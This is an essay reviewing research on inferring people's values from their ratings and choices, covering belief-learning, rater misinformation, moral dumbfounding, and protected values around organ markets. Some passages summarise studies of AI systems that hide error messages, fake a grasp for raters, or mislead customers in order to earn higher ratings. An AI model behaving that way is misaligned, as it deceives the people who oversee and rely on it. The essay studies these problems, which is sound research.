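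Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid much of this ambiguity by first learning a person's beliefs from tasks where they already know what the person wants. They assume that people act nearly optimally given their beliefs about how the world works, and that these beliefs stay the same from task to task. The learner then uses the estimated beliefs to infer people's goals in new tasks.

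Even when the goals are known, one task isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs, because their actions always fit the belief that whatever they do will lead straight to success. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks and, in some experiments, assume that people's beliefs are not too far from reality. In a simulation, a method that learned beliefs and goals together did better than chance but much worse than their method.

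They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program found that their moves would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. For each move, it then worked out where the craft would have gone in the slower game and chose the move that would take it there in the real one. With this help, the players landed successfully far more often. Their average agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

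The estimated beliefs were useful, but they may not have been what the players believed. Someone who knows exactly how fast the game runs but can't react in time would make similar mistakes, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may plan with a simplified picture even when they know better. If the program mistook slow reactions for a false belief, its help would still work in the game, but the same mistake could matter in a moral case because it would suggest correcting a belief the person doesn't hold.

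A moral version of this method would need decisions that depend on the same belief but where the person's goal is clear, and bets might work. If a ticket pays $10 when auditors find exploitation, Ann should be willing to pay up to $8 for it and Ben up to $1, assuming they care only about the money and don't mind the risk. A learner could estimate their beliefs from these prices and combine the estimates with their votes. But people who find the sale of kidneys repugnant may well find betting on it repugnant too.

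People also learn while a system observes them, so their beliefs may change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices improve with experience. If the system assumes only that the person's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action they prefer in each situation, but generally not how they rank the other actions. Stronger assumptions about how people choose while they learn give guarantees about the whole reward function, with accuracy that depends on how often the person visits each situation. In Ann's case, the system could eventually learn from the weak assumption that she prefers payment at a 10% risk, but not how much exploitation it would take to change her mind.

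### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who rate AI systems often have to guess both what the system did and what will result. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. When a rater sees no error, the installation may still have failed. If raters tend to be optimistic when they see no errors, standard training teaches the assistant to hide them.

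Lang and colleagues assume that the rater scores what they see by averaging over what might have happened:

score(o) = Σ B(h|o) × G(h)

Here o is what the rater sees, h is a possible history, B(h|o) is the probability the rater gives that history, and G(h) is how good the rater would consider it. A system trained on these scores learns to make things look good. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a system that performs worse than it could because of this training will make raters overestimate it more than they would the best system, sacrifice real performance to stop them underestimating it, or do both.

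If the learner knows B, it can try to work backwards to G. Suppose Ann rates two reports on paid schemes. One mentions only transplants, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that it leaves out exploitation. The other includes an audit, which brings her estimate down to 10%. Writing x for her score for payment with exploitation and y for payment without it, her ratings give two equations:

- 0.8x + 0.2y = −3
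- 0.1x + 0.9y = +4

The only solution is x = −5 and y = +5, which is correct. Ben thinks the risk is 10% whichever report he reads, so both of his ratings give the same equation, 0.1x + 0.9y = −3. His real values of −12 and −2 satisfy it, but so do −75 and +5, which would describe someone who likes payment but strongly objects to exploitation. Even with an exact model of Ben's beliefs, the learner can't determine whether he objects to payment itself. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can be large enough to make the resulting system arbitrarily bad, though in some cases the ambiguity disappears.

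Errors about B also matter. If the learner assumed that Ann read a 50% risk into the short report, it would get −11.75 and +5.75, and would overestimate by 75% how much she minds exploitation.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs in terms of features, because nobody could write down the rater's probabilities for every possible history. The paper uses a well-known case in which raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand and thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew what the raters believed could credit grasping rather than hovering in front of the camera. In general, the learner needs to know which features people see in each example and how strongly. It can then recover their values if combinations of their beliefs about the examples cover everything that could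 really happen. Ben's two reports don't meet this condition.

Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to know a rater's features exactly. They prove that a richer set of features is enough if a linear formula can translate it into the rater's own features in a way that fits the rater's beliefs. They suggest taking such a set from the internal representations of large AI models, but report no experiments on this part of their work.

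They also point out that a model with a single feature called "goodness" would fit any ratings. It would be useless, because anyone who knows how much goodness a rater sees in something already knows the rater's values. Moral vocabulary makes this a practical worry. If Ben says that selling a kidney is degrading, a learner might record "degrading" as a feature he believes the sale has, and look for evidence that could correct him. But Ben may be using the word only to express his objection to the sale.

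Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct for mistakes about hidden facts, either. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that has to estimate the hidden state of the world. Errors in that estimate add a term to the error in the learned reward, separate from the term that shrinks with more comparisons.

### A test with human raters

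Most of these results come from proofs and simulations, but Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested on real people whether beliefs affect the preferences that reward models learn from. They proposed a variant of cumulative advantage in which people judge an action by how they think the system will behave afterwards, instead of assuming that it will behave perfectly. For example, a person would favor a fast route along a cliff only if they thought the driver was skilled enough to drive it safely.

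Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to help improve a self-driving car in a simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared the same 15 pairs of clips, and each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one. All the clips showed legal driving. After attention checks, the researchers analysed data from 46 people per group.

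Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the good drive did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was about 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

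A standard reward model would treat this as a difference in how much people value caution. Dandekar and colleagues attribute it to beliefs about the car, and participants' written comments support this explanation, since those who had seen the crash described the car's abilities less favourably. But a crash video could also make people more averse to danger in general, whatever they think of this car. The researchers did not measure this effect or test whether the belief-based model, fitted to the answers, would recover the same values from both groups.

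Dandekar and colleagues used simulated raters to get a rough estimate of how much raters' beliefs about a robot affect its performance. They trained the robot to cross a grid with cliffs, and varied how often it moved at random and how often the raters thought it did. When it never moved at random, it earned 7.92 points if the raters knew this, but only 3.47 if they thought it did so half the time. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best result, but a robot that moved at random 10% of the time did better with raters who thought it never did (3.11) than with raters who knew the truth (1.47).

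Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of what the system does before asking for their preferences. They warn that a company could use the same technique to manipulate people by showing only flattering examples. The equivalent for a moral question would be to give people accurate information about the consequences and see which objections remain.

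## Experiments that remove the factual objection

In an information test, a researcher changes what people believe about an option, keeps the option the same, and sees how much of the opposition remains. For example, Ann changed her vote when a study convinced her that payment rarely exploits donors, while Ben kept his.

Researchers can change the belief by presenting evidence, or they can ask people to suppose that something is true. The second method is easier and can cover facts that nobody has established yet, but people then have to set aside what they expect to happen.

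Laws sometimes allow a similar comparison. *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2006) describes a measure that California voters passed in 1998 by 60% to 40%. It bans killing horses for people to eat but not for other purposes, and Roth notes that selling horse meat as pet food is apparently legal. Concern for the horses can't be the whole reason for the ban, because the measure still allows them to be killed for other purposes.

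### Markets in organs and babies

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the test on markets in transplant organs and babies for adoption, in research for *Coping With Trade-Offs* (2000). According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan, about 90% of those surveyed opposed these markets. Their main reasons were that the rich would get the organs and babies, desperation would drive the poor to sell, and there might be other ways to solve the problem.

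Tetlock then asked whether they would still object if the poor received vouchers for organs or babies, everyone had a generous guaranteed income, and every method that didn't involve a market had failed. About 60% still did, so roughly a third of the original opponents stopped objecting once he had addressed the reasons they had given.

Caplan concludes that there is no pleasing most people. The results don't show that 60% of people object to these markets in themselves, or that the other 30% objected only to the consequences. The 60% may have had other fears that a guaranteed income does not address, such as sellers not understanding the risks of surgery or a baby not going to a good home.

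Tetlock's last condition both corrects a belief and makes refusing a market more harmful, because if everything else has failed, refusing means that patients die. The 30% could therefore include people who think that selling organs is wrong in itself, but not wrong enough to outweigh those deaths. Asking people again after each condition would have helped to separate them from the people who were worried about desperate sellers.

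### Telling people about the organ shortage

Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015), in *Sacred Values?*, gave people evidence instead of asking them to make an assumption. They recruited 3,417 Americans online and had some of them read a text of about 500 words on the organ shortage. It described the deaths, waiting times and costs, then several proposed remedies, including kidney exchanges and regulated payments to donors or their families. The others read nothing or read about the flu.

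People may hesitate to admit that they support paying for organs, so the researchers asked indirectly. Half of each group saw four unrelated statements and reported how many they agreed with, but not which ones. The other half saw the same four statements and a fifth in favour of payment. In a hypothetical example, if the first half agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second half with 2.5, about 50% of the group would support payment. This method protects everyone's privacy, but it doesn't show which individuals support payment, so a system could not use it to learn one person's values.

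Support was 52.6% among people who had not read about organs and 72.8% among those who had, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 33). Reading about the flu made no difference.

This is a large effect for a five-minute intervention, but it does not show that the opposition was instrumental. Someone who dislikes the sale of organs in itself could read the text, learn that payment would save more lives than they had thought, and decide that the lives matter more. Elias and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between efficiency and moral discomfort. Their result is therefore good evidence that many people will set their objection aside to save more lives, but much weaker evidence about whether the objection is terminal or instrumental. The 27% who remained opposed are no easier to interpret, because learning about the shortage would not reassure someone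 who fears that payment exploits the poor.

To find out whether an objection rests on a fear of exploitation, researchers have to change people's beliefs about exploitation. The later survey by Elias and colleagues, which found that about 21% opposed payment however many transplants it produced, came closer to this by varying the form and amount of payment. Some respondents considered cash and others considered tax credits, tuition vouchers and similar benefits, which are less likely to tempt someone who urgently needs money. The amount was either $30,000 or $100,000. Neither the form of payment nor the amount significantly affected support.

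That result counts a little against desperation as the main worry. But a tuition voucher also looks less like a price, so it changes the option as well as its likely effects. If the vouchers had raised support, they might have reassured people who fear exploitation or satisfied people who dislike buying and selling.

The respondents who opposed payment at every level seem to have meant what they said. The researchers offered respondents an extra $1 if they would let the researchers give $1 to a foundation that favours compensating donors. Only 21% of these opponents agreed, compared with 43% of the other respondents.

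### Information that changes more than beliefs

Another experiment gives some reason to doubt the assumption behind an information test, that new facts don't change people's values. In *Markets and Morals*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015) gave people texts that contained no facts about organs, then used the same indirect method to measure their support for organ payments.

| Text | Support for organ payments without the text | Change after reading it |
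|---|---|---|
| The organ shortage and possible remedies (from the first experiment) | 53% | Up 20 points |
| The general benefits of markets | 68% | Down 10 points, not statistically significant |
| Evidence that legal indoor prostitution reduced violence and disease | 68% | Down 20 points |

The text on prostitution reported good results from legalization, yet it reduced support for paying for organs. Most of the drop came from women, whose support fell from 69% to 37%. It is hard to see which belief about organs the text could have corrected. Perhaps it made organ payments more repugnant by leading readers to think of them as another way of selling the body.

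I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures. Support among people who read no text was 15 points higher than in the first experiment, although both experiments recruited from the same website, and subgroup results are less precise than overall ones. Still, if a text about one subject can move opinion on another this much, a change of opinion after reading doesn't prove that a corrected belief caused it.

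The same information can also push people in opposite directions. In further tests for *Sacred Values?*, the prostitution text raised men's support for legal prostitution and lowered women's, with no significant effect overall. Elias and colleagues suggest that the text may have made women dwell on prostitution and find it more repugnant. Alternatively, women may have expected larger benefits from legalization than the text reported, and so lowered their support without changing their values.

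### When people do not believe the story

The best-known attempt to remove every factual objection is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college. They decide to have sex once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, tried the story on about 30 American students and argued against the reasons they gave for condemning what the siblings did. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, the interviewer could point to the contraception.

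At first 20% of the students said what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others ran out of reasons but would not change their minds. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. Jonathan Haidt told The Believer magazine (2005) that some students seemed flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said it was just wrong.

Haidt took people's inability to give reasons for their moral judgments as evidence that the judgments come from quick feelings and that people look for reasons afterwards. But we would also expect someone with a terminal value to say "it's just wrong." Hume's man who hates pain can't give a further reason for hating it, and we don't think he is confused.

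Both interpretations assume that the students accepted the story as harmless. To test whether people do, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, had 24 students rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. These students readily believed that Julie and Mark would keep the secret (83). They did not believe that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the pair or those close to them (20).

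In a second study, Royzman and colleagues repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. An interviewer reminded nearly all of them that, according to the story, no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but they dropped most of their reasons, going from an average of two each to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which would normally count as dumbfounding. Yet when the interviewer then asked whether they could believe there would be no bad consequences, all 21 said no.

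So the argument had changed what the students were willing to say but not what they believed. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm. An information test that recorded only their verdicts and reasons would have classed them as people who still object when they believe there is no harm, although they still believed there was harm.

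In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who had no reason to object. Of 53 students, 14 both believed the story was harmless and agreed that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it hurts someone. Four of the 14 had still disapproved of Julie and Mark. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one student out of 53 who met the strict definition of dumbfounding.

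Dumbfounded people lack reasons by definition, so the study reasonably excluded students who think that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it harms nobody. But those students, 42% of the total, are the most likely to object to incest in itself. The study therefore suggests that dumbfounding is rare among students like those in the sample, but it isn't evidence that terminal objections are rare.

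Other psychologists think Royzman and colleagues excluded too many people. *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) argues that endorsing a reason does not show that the reason guides someone's judgment, and reports that few people applied harm-based reasons consistently across contexts. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated the rate of false exclusions at 50% under Royzman's criteria and less than 10% under stricter criteria. Some people still counted as dumbfounded under the stricter criteria.

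McHugh and colleagues also offer a different explanation of dumbfounding. People rarely discuss taboo acts, so they may learn through repetition to class them as wrong without considering why. Such an objection would survive the correction of any belief about harm, because it never depended on that belief. An information test would not show whether the objection would also survive a few minutes' thought about why the act is wrong.

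One simple precaution is to ask people whether they accept the facts. When Elias and colleagues asked, about 90% of those who read about the organ shortage found the text reliable. That is reassuring, but someone can trust a text about the shortage and still doubt that a payment scheme would work as intended.

### When the verdict comes first

Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that some of their students may have expected harm because they had already judged the act to be wrong. If so, their belief about harm came from their moral judgment, and correcting the belief will not change the judgment.

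In *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*, Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla looked for beliefs of this kind. In their first experiment, 94 British students read stories about incest, necrophilia and eating a steak grown from human cells. In one version of each story, nobody suffered bad consequences. Students rated the effect on other people from 1 (much more benefit than harm) to 9 (much more harm than benefit). Even for the version without bad consequences, the average rating was 6.07, on the harmful side of the midpoint. Angrier students saw more harm, but disgust made no difference once the researchers controlled for anger.

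The link between anger and perceived harm doesn't show which causes the other, since people also get angry because they see harm. To test this, the researchers ran two further experiments in which some students had to remember a seven-digit number while they judged a story about a scientist. In one version her action broke the taboo on eating human flesh, and in the other it broke no taboo. If people come up with a harm afterwards to justify their anger, doing so should take effort, so the memory task should reduce the harm they report without making them less angry.

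Neither experiment is conclusive. In the first, the taboo made students more likely to say that the scientist had violated other people's rights. This effect was significant only without the memory task, but it did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.78). In the second, the difference was significant, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. The abstract and discussion report the effect only in students without the memory task, while a sentence in the results reports it only in students with the task.

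The evidence does support the claim that breaking a taboo can by itself lead people to see a violation of rights. In the last experiment, students rated the violation at 3.45 out of 9 on average when the act broke a taboo and 2.56 when it didn't, so most did not see a serious one. The taboo had no effect on their ratings of actual harm. This matters for the information test because a researcher can present evidence that nobody got hurt, but can't show that nobody's rights were violated by studying consequences.

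A learner that trusts people's stated beliefs could go badly wrong here. Suppose Ben, when asked to defend his vote, says that exploitation is 80% likely, although he would not bet on it. That figure would explain his whole score of −3, so the learner would conclude that he has no objection to payment itself and would approve of it once he saw a good study. But he would still vote no, and he might well cite another harm that the study did not cover.

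### Beliefs that nobody asked about

Even if people accept every fact they are given, their remaining opposition may rest on a belief the researcher never mentioned. Roth warns that people often have several objections to a market at once, which makes it hard to attribute a ban to one cause. As a simple case, he uses dwarf tossing, in which bar customers pay to throw a person with dwarfism. Some places ban it outright instead of requiring helmets and kneepads, which suggests injuries are not the main concern.

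A French performer challenged a ban on dwarf tossing, arguing that dignity consists in having a job. He lost in France's highest administrative court, which held that the activity was an affront to human dignity, and then before the United Nations Human Rights Committee. The dignity objection seems terminal and may be, but Roth interprets the rulings as treating human dignity as a public good that the activity damages for everyone. Someone who opposes dwarf tossing because it teaches spectators to despise people with dwarfism is predicting a harm that helmets would not prevent.

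Fears about wider social effects are common in moral disputes. In an interview about assisted dying, The New Bazaar's *Sex, Drugs, and Death* (2026), Roth mentions worries that patients will stop trusting doctors and that weakening norms will lead society down a slippery slope. A survey might ask people to suppose that a patient is of sound mind, in great pain and under no pressure. Those assumptions would not reassure someone who is worried about what happens to medicine over the next 30 years.

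People may hold such beliefs without mentioning them, even when they describe an act as wrong in itself. In their third study, Royzman and colleagues asked students who thought breaking a moral norm was inherently wrong to give a further reason. About 71% of the reasons appealed to bad consequences for people in general, such as what would happen if everybody ignored the norm. The question may have prompted some students to invent a reason they had never considered. But if even some of them already held the reasons they gave, calling an act "inherently wrong" is a poor guide to what people value for its own sake.

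Psychologists have had much the same argument about genetically modified food. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) found that 64% of Americans in their survey opposed it. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These absolute opponents were more easily disgusted than other respondents. Scott and colleagues concluded that evidence about risks and benefits would not sway many of them.

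Royzman and colleagues replied in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2020) that people mostly oppose genetically modified food because they think it is unsafe and of doubtful value. The statement about risks and benefits asks people to set those beliefs aside, as the story of Julie and Mark does. Someone convinced that the food causes cancer may agree that it should be banned "whatever the risks" to say they are strongly against it, without imagining a world in which it is safe.

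Agreement with the statement is a sign of a protected value, but it doesn't show whether respondents would still refuse if they came to believe that the food was safe. To find out, researchers would first have to convince people that the food is safe and then ask them about a ban.

Fixing one of these problems tends to make another worse. A narrow condition, such as "no donor is poor", is believable but leaves other fears unaddressed. A broad one, such as "this has no bad effects on anyone, ever", covers every fear but is so contrary to what people expect that few will accept it. The best method is probably to ask people what worries them, address each worry in turn and check each time that they are convinced, though this would take much longer than a survey.

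### Rating advice after seeing the result

AI researchers have developed a form of information test for chatbot training. People usually rate a chatbot's advice before they know how it turned out, so the chatbot can earn a high rating by making them too optimistic. For example, it might tell a customer that a television has a feature it lacks.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing raters the likely consequences of a chatbot's advice before they score it. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, an AI model simulates those consequences, such as the customer buying the television and finding that the feature is missing. Chatbots trained this way served users better than chatbots trained on immediate ratings, both in simulations and in tests with people.

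Shopping is an easy case for this method because everyone knows roughly what the customer wants, and nobody thinks that buying a television is wrong in itself. For a moral question, raters could read about a scheme to pay kidney donors and then see how it turned out. If the simulated outcomes included exploitation 10% of the time, which is the true risk in the example, Ann's ratings would average +4 and Ben's −3. These match their scores after reading the study, so in this case hindsight ratings would give the learner their informed preferences.

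The averages would not show why Ben objects, because a person who likes payment but finds exploitation extremely abhorrent could also average −3. The learner would have to keep the ratings for different outcomes separate to detect that Ben rates payment at −2 even when it exploits nobody. Developers who want only a single reward for each piece of advice have little reason to do so.

The result also depends on the simulator. If it showed exploitation 80% of the time, Ann would average −3, the same as when she was misinformed. A simulator that follows one donor for a year would leave out any slow change in how people think about the body. Raters may also disbelieve a simulated happy ending, as Royzman's students disbelieved the one they read.

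Real outcomes would be more convincing, but they exist only for schemes that somebody has tried. They can also distort how people judge a decision. Royzman and colleagues cite experiments by Baron and Hershey, who found in 1988 that knowing how a decision turned out affected how people rated its quality, even when they should have ignored the outcome. A rater who learns that a reckless payment scheme happened to hurt nobody may therefore approve of it, although neither their values nor the real risk has changed.

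## Experiments that vary the size and risk of the sacrifice

In a trade-off test, a researcher offers a larger benefit, a smaller harm or a lower chance of harm, and sees whether people who said "never" still refuse. If they accept on some terms, "never" was too strong. Psychologists have used such tests mainly to find out what people mean by "never".

### Rules about acts

Baron and Spranca treat protected values as rules about acts, not as enormous values placed on outcomes. *Attending to Moral Values*, a review of this research by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, repeats their argument that someone who put infinite value on saving fish species would have to spend all their time and money on fish, which hardly anyone does. A rule against wiping out fish species demands much less, since most people can keep it by doing nothing.

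The theory makes several predictions about people with protected values:

- They should be insensitive to quantity. If the act is what's wrong, destroying one species should be about as bad as destroying a hundred.
- Their concern should be agent-relative, meaning that they care about their own part in the harm as well as whether it happens. For example, they should feel more obliged to stop their own government than a foreign one, even with equal influence over both.
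- They should see the rule as a moral obligation that binds everyone, including people who disagree with it.

Baron and Spranca also expected anger at proposed trade-offs, and wishful thinking that no trade-off is necessary.

Lim and Baron tested these predictions on students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. For each of 20 actions, the students said whether they did not oppose it, opposed it unless the benefits were great enough, or opposed it under any circumstances. About 55% of answers expressed absolute opposition. The table shows the share who agreed with other statements about the same actions.

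| Statement | Not opposed | Opposed but would trade | Opposed absolutely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in a company or government that does this is wrong | 34% | 51% | 84% |
| It would be wrong even where everyone accepted it | 40% | 62% | 87% |
| People must try to stop it, even if they don't think so | 36% | 58% | 83% |
| It is worse if twice as many people do it | 43% | 50% | 36% |

Agreement with the first three statements rises steadily with the strength of opposition, so absolute opponents may simply be stronger opponents. The last row is better evidence for the theory, because absolute opponents cared less about numbers than milder opponents did. But the difference is modest, and half of the milder opponents didn't agree that more was worse either.

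One of the 20 actions was letting people sell organs for whatever price they could get. Absolute opposition was 30% in Malaysia, 41% in the United States and 58% in Singapore. When Lim and Baron discussed the subject with Singaporean students, the students seemed to be worried about fairness, because they thought only the rich could afford organs. Like the Americans in Elias and colleagues' survey who worried about unfairness, they might drop their objection if a public agency bought the organs and gave them out by need. The questionnaire would still record that objection as absolute.

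### Asking people for exceptions

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people say "never" without looking for exceptions, as someone might agree that all apples are red. They went back to the 50 students who had judged 13 actions and asked them to think of benefits that would make each forbidden action acceptable. The students found an exception for 53% of their protected values. They found exceptions most often for eating tuna caught by boats that kill many dolphins (79%) and least often for building a water system with lead pipes (39%). Yet they withdrew only about 10% of their "never" answers.

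Baron and Leshner's fourth experiment added a comparison group. They asked 63 people online about eight actions, had some of them write down possible exceptions, and then asked everyone the same questions again. In the two groups that looked for exceptions to only half of the actions, the share of protected answers fell from 48% to 34% for those actions and went from 46% to 47% for the others. A few minutes' thought removed some absolute answers, but the effect did not extend to actions people had not been asked to think about.

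The instructions suggested that people might be able to imagine an exception if they tried, so some may have changed their answers to oblige. But of 51 protected answers that Baron and Leshner challenged, 34 stayed protected, including 16 where the person had just written down an exception. Perhaps these people thought the exception was too far-fetched to count, or were using "never" to say how strongly they felt.

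The exceptions themselves were mostly of one type. In 20 of the 33 that people gave for protected values, they would sacrifice something only to save more of the same thing, such as one species for several. Psychologists call a choice between two protected values, such as one life against another, a tragic trade-off. A taboo trade-off weighs a protected value against money or another ordinary good. Someone who accepts a tragic trade-off may still refuse every taboo one, so it would be a mistake to read these exceptions as a price. (The questionnaire had also just asked people about trades of species for species, which may have put the idea in their heads.)

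Baron and Leshner studied tragic trade-offs in another experiment, in which 52 people imagined being president and having to cut one of two government programs. When both programs served protected values, people thought in 66% of cases that neither cut would be immoral. They settled these conflicts in much the same way as conflicts between ordinary values. But in 23% of cases they said that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% for ordinary values. That fits the prediction about wishful thinking and suggests that some people keep an absolute rule partly because they believe it will never require them to give up much.

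### Lowering the risk

If no benefit could make up for losing a species, then none should justify a policy that risks losing one, because a government that repeatedly takes a 10% chance of causing an extinction will cause one in about one in ten of its decisions. Baron and Leshner used this reasoning in their sixth experiment, in which 49 people played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat.

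The possible benefits ranged from cheaper farming in the United States to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache for one eater in a million to the extinction of several species. For each pair of benefit and harm, people rated the wheat at different probabilities. They then said whether it was acceptable at a low enough risk, only if there was no harm, or not even then. Baron and Leshner counted the last two answers as protected values. These are the shares of cases in which people approved the wheat when its benefit was certain:

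| Chance of harm | Cases without a protected value | Cases with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 7.5% |

In 43% of the cases where people insisted on no harm at all, they had just approved a small risk of it. Their insistence also depended on the stakes. People gave protected answers in 11% of cases when the harm was a stomach ache and 33% when it was several extinctions. The rate varied with the benefit too, which it should not do if people would refuse whatever the benefit. It was 30% when the benefit was cheaper American wheat, but 19% when it was more food for countries with shortages or less malnutrition.

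Baron and Leshner considered that people might treat a chance of 1 in 10 million as zero, in which case they could approve the wheat and still hold an absolute value. So a seventh experiment also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. People with protected values responded to the amount, and the strength of their response did not differ significantly from other people's. When the risk was lowest and the harm was a single occurrence, people with protected values accepted the action more than half the time.

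In both experiments, the program made people revise any answer that rated a worse option above a better one, so random variation in their answers could only look like sensitivity to risk. This makes the trends weaker evidence of that sensitivity. But the forced revisions don't explain why people with protected values approved anything, since they could have refused every time.

The wheat experiment also partly tests the effect of information, because lowering the risk changes what people expect the wheat to do. Only 4% of answers rejected the wheat even if it did no harm, while 19% accepted it only if it did no harm. So most people with a protected answer were refusing to trade away a human life or a species, and their objection to the wheat itself was instrumental. This is hard to reconcile with the survey by Scott, Inbar and Rozin, in which most American opponents of genetically modified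 food wanted it banned whatever the risks and benefits. The experiment had only 49 participants, mostly students, but we would expect this contrast if Royzman and colleagues are right that such opponents are thinking of a food they believe to be unsafe.

### Practical reasons for absolute rules

Baron and Leshner let people choose reasons for their answers, and two of the reasons are instrumental. One is that an exception would gradually lead people to do the same thing in cases where it was wrong. The other is that nobody can reliably recognise a justified exception, which is also the reason for the absolute rule against terrorism.

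| Reason | Cuts to government programs | Engineered wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery slope | 23% of cases | 25% of cases |
| Nobody can recognise the exceptions, or be certain of no harm | 15% | 16% |

People could choose several reasons, so the figures overlap and should not be added. In the study of government programs, people said in 25% of answers that a cut was immoral whatever the consequences, and they chose the slippery slope about as often. Baron and Leshner treated both reasons as signs of a protected value in that study. About 57% of all answers met their definition, so roughly four in ten protected answers included a slippery slope and about a quarter included unrecognisable exceptions.

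Baron and Leshner play down the unrecognisable exceptions, since people seldom chose that reason in an earlier experiment. A list of reasons may also prompt people to tick ones they had never considered. But a slippery slope is a prediction about how other people will behave, and evidence could show it is wrong. Someone who rejects kidney payments because they fear a slippery slope might do so however many extra transplants the payments would provide, and then change their mind after 20 years of a scheme that never expanded.

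### Acts and omissions

If protected values are rules about acts, people who hold them should object more to causing a harm than to allowing a larger one. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, found that people often judge a harmful act worse than a harmful failure to act, even when the motives and results are the same. They called this omission bias.

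*Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) connected the two ideas in its title. In one of its scenarios, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out two other species downstream. Participants say whether they would open the dam, then give the largest number of species they would wipe out to save the 20. Someone who cared only about how many species survive would answer 19. People with protected values gave lower numbers than others, and some would not sacrifice even one species.

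The refusal makes the outcome worse by the person's own standard, so this is probably the best evidence in these experiments that people sometimes object to an act in itself. Baron and Leshner found the same link, though it was not strong (a correlation of −0.35 between a person's share of protected values and their average limit).

But a refusal to act can have other causes. Spranca and colleagues found that omission bias was associated with the judgment that omissions don't cause outcomes, which is partly a belief about causation. People may also see unintended differences between the options. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) mentions an unpublished study in which people could give up 100 square miles of national park to save 1,000 square miles of similar forest from logging. Many of those who declined said that the park might have historical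 or sentimental value, or that they had a duty to protect parks. They rarely said that it would be wrong to cause the damage.

In their main experiment, Tanner and Medin gave 78 students four environmental problems, each with a choice between acting and doing nothing. One option had a certain result and the other was a gamble with the same average result. Students with three or four protected values chose to act 66% of the time, compared with 45% for those with at most one, which looks like the reverse of omission bias.

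The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of protected values. Ritov and Baron's students had protected values against doing something, such as causing an extinction. Tanner and Medin asked whether people should do something, such as vaccinate children, no matter how small the benefits. People who see a duty to act are, unsurprisingly, more likely to act. In *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, Baron and Ritov (2009) again found that protected values went with omission bias. They also changed people's apparent emotional responses without changing their protected values or omission bias, which suggests that emotion isn't the only cause. To predict whether someone with a protected value about fish will open the dam, a learner has to distinguish the rule "do not kill fish species" from the rule "save fish species".

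Tanner and Medin also varied whether the results were described as lives saved or lives lost, which usually affects people's choices. Students with few protected values chose an act with a certain result 69% of the time when they read about lives saved, but 31% when they read about lives lost. For students with many protected values, the figures were 80% and 69%, and the difference was not significant. Each condition had only about five to eight students per group, so the comparison is rough. But if it holds up, protected values can make people's choices more stable, which we would not expect of weakly held values.

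### The dispute over quantity

The claim that people with protected values ignore quantity has weaker support. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 students the dam problem and two similar ones. Half answered Ritov and Baron's questions, and the other half answered five yes-or-no questions about each problem. For the dam, they said whether they would open it if doing so killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species.

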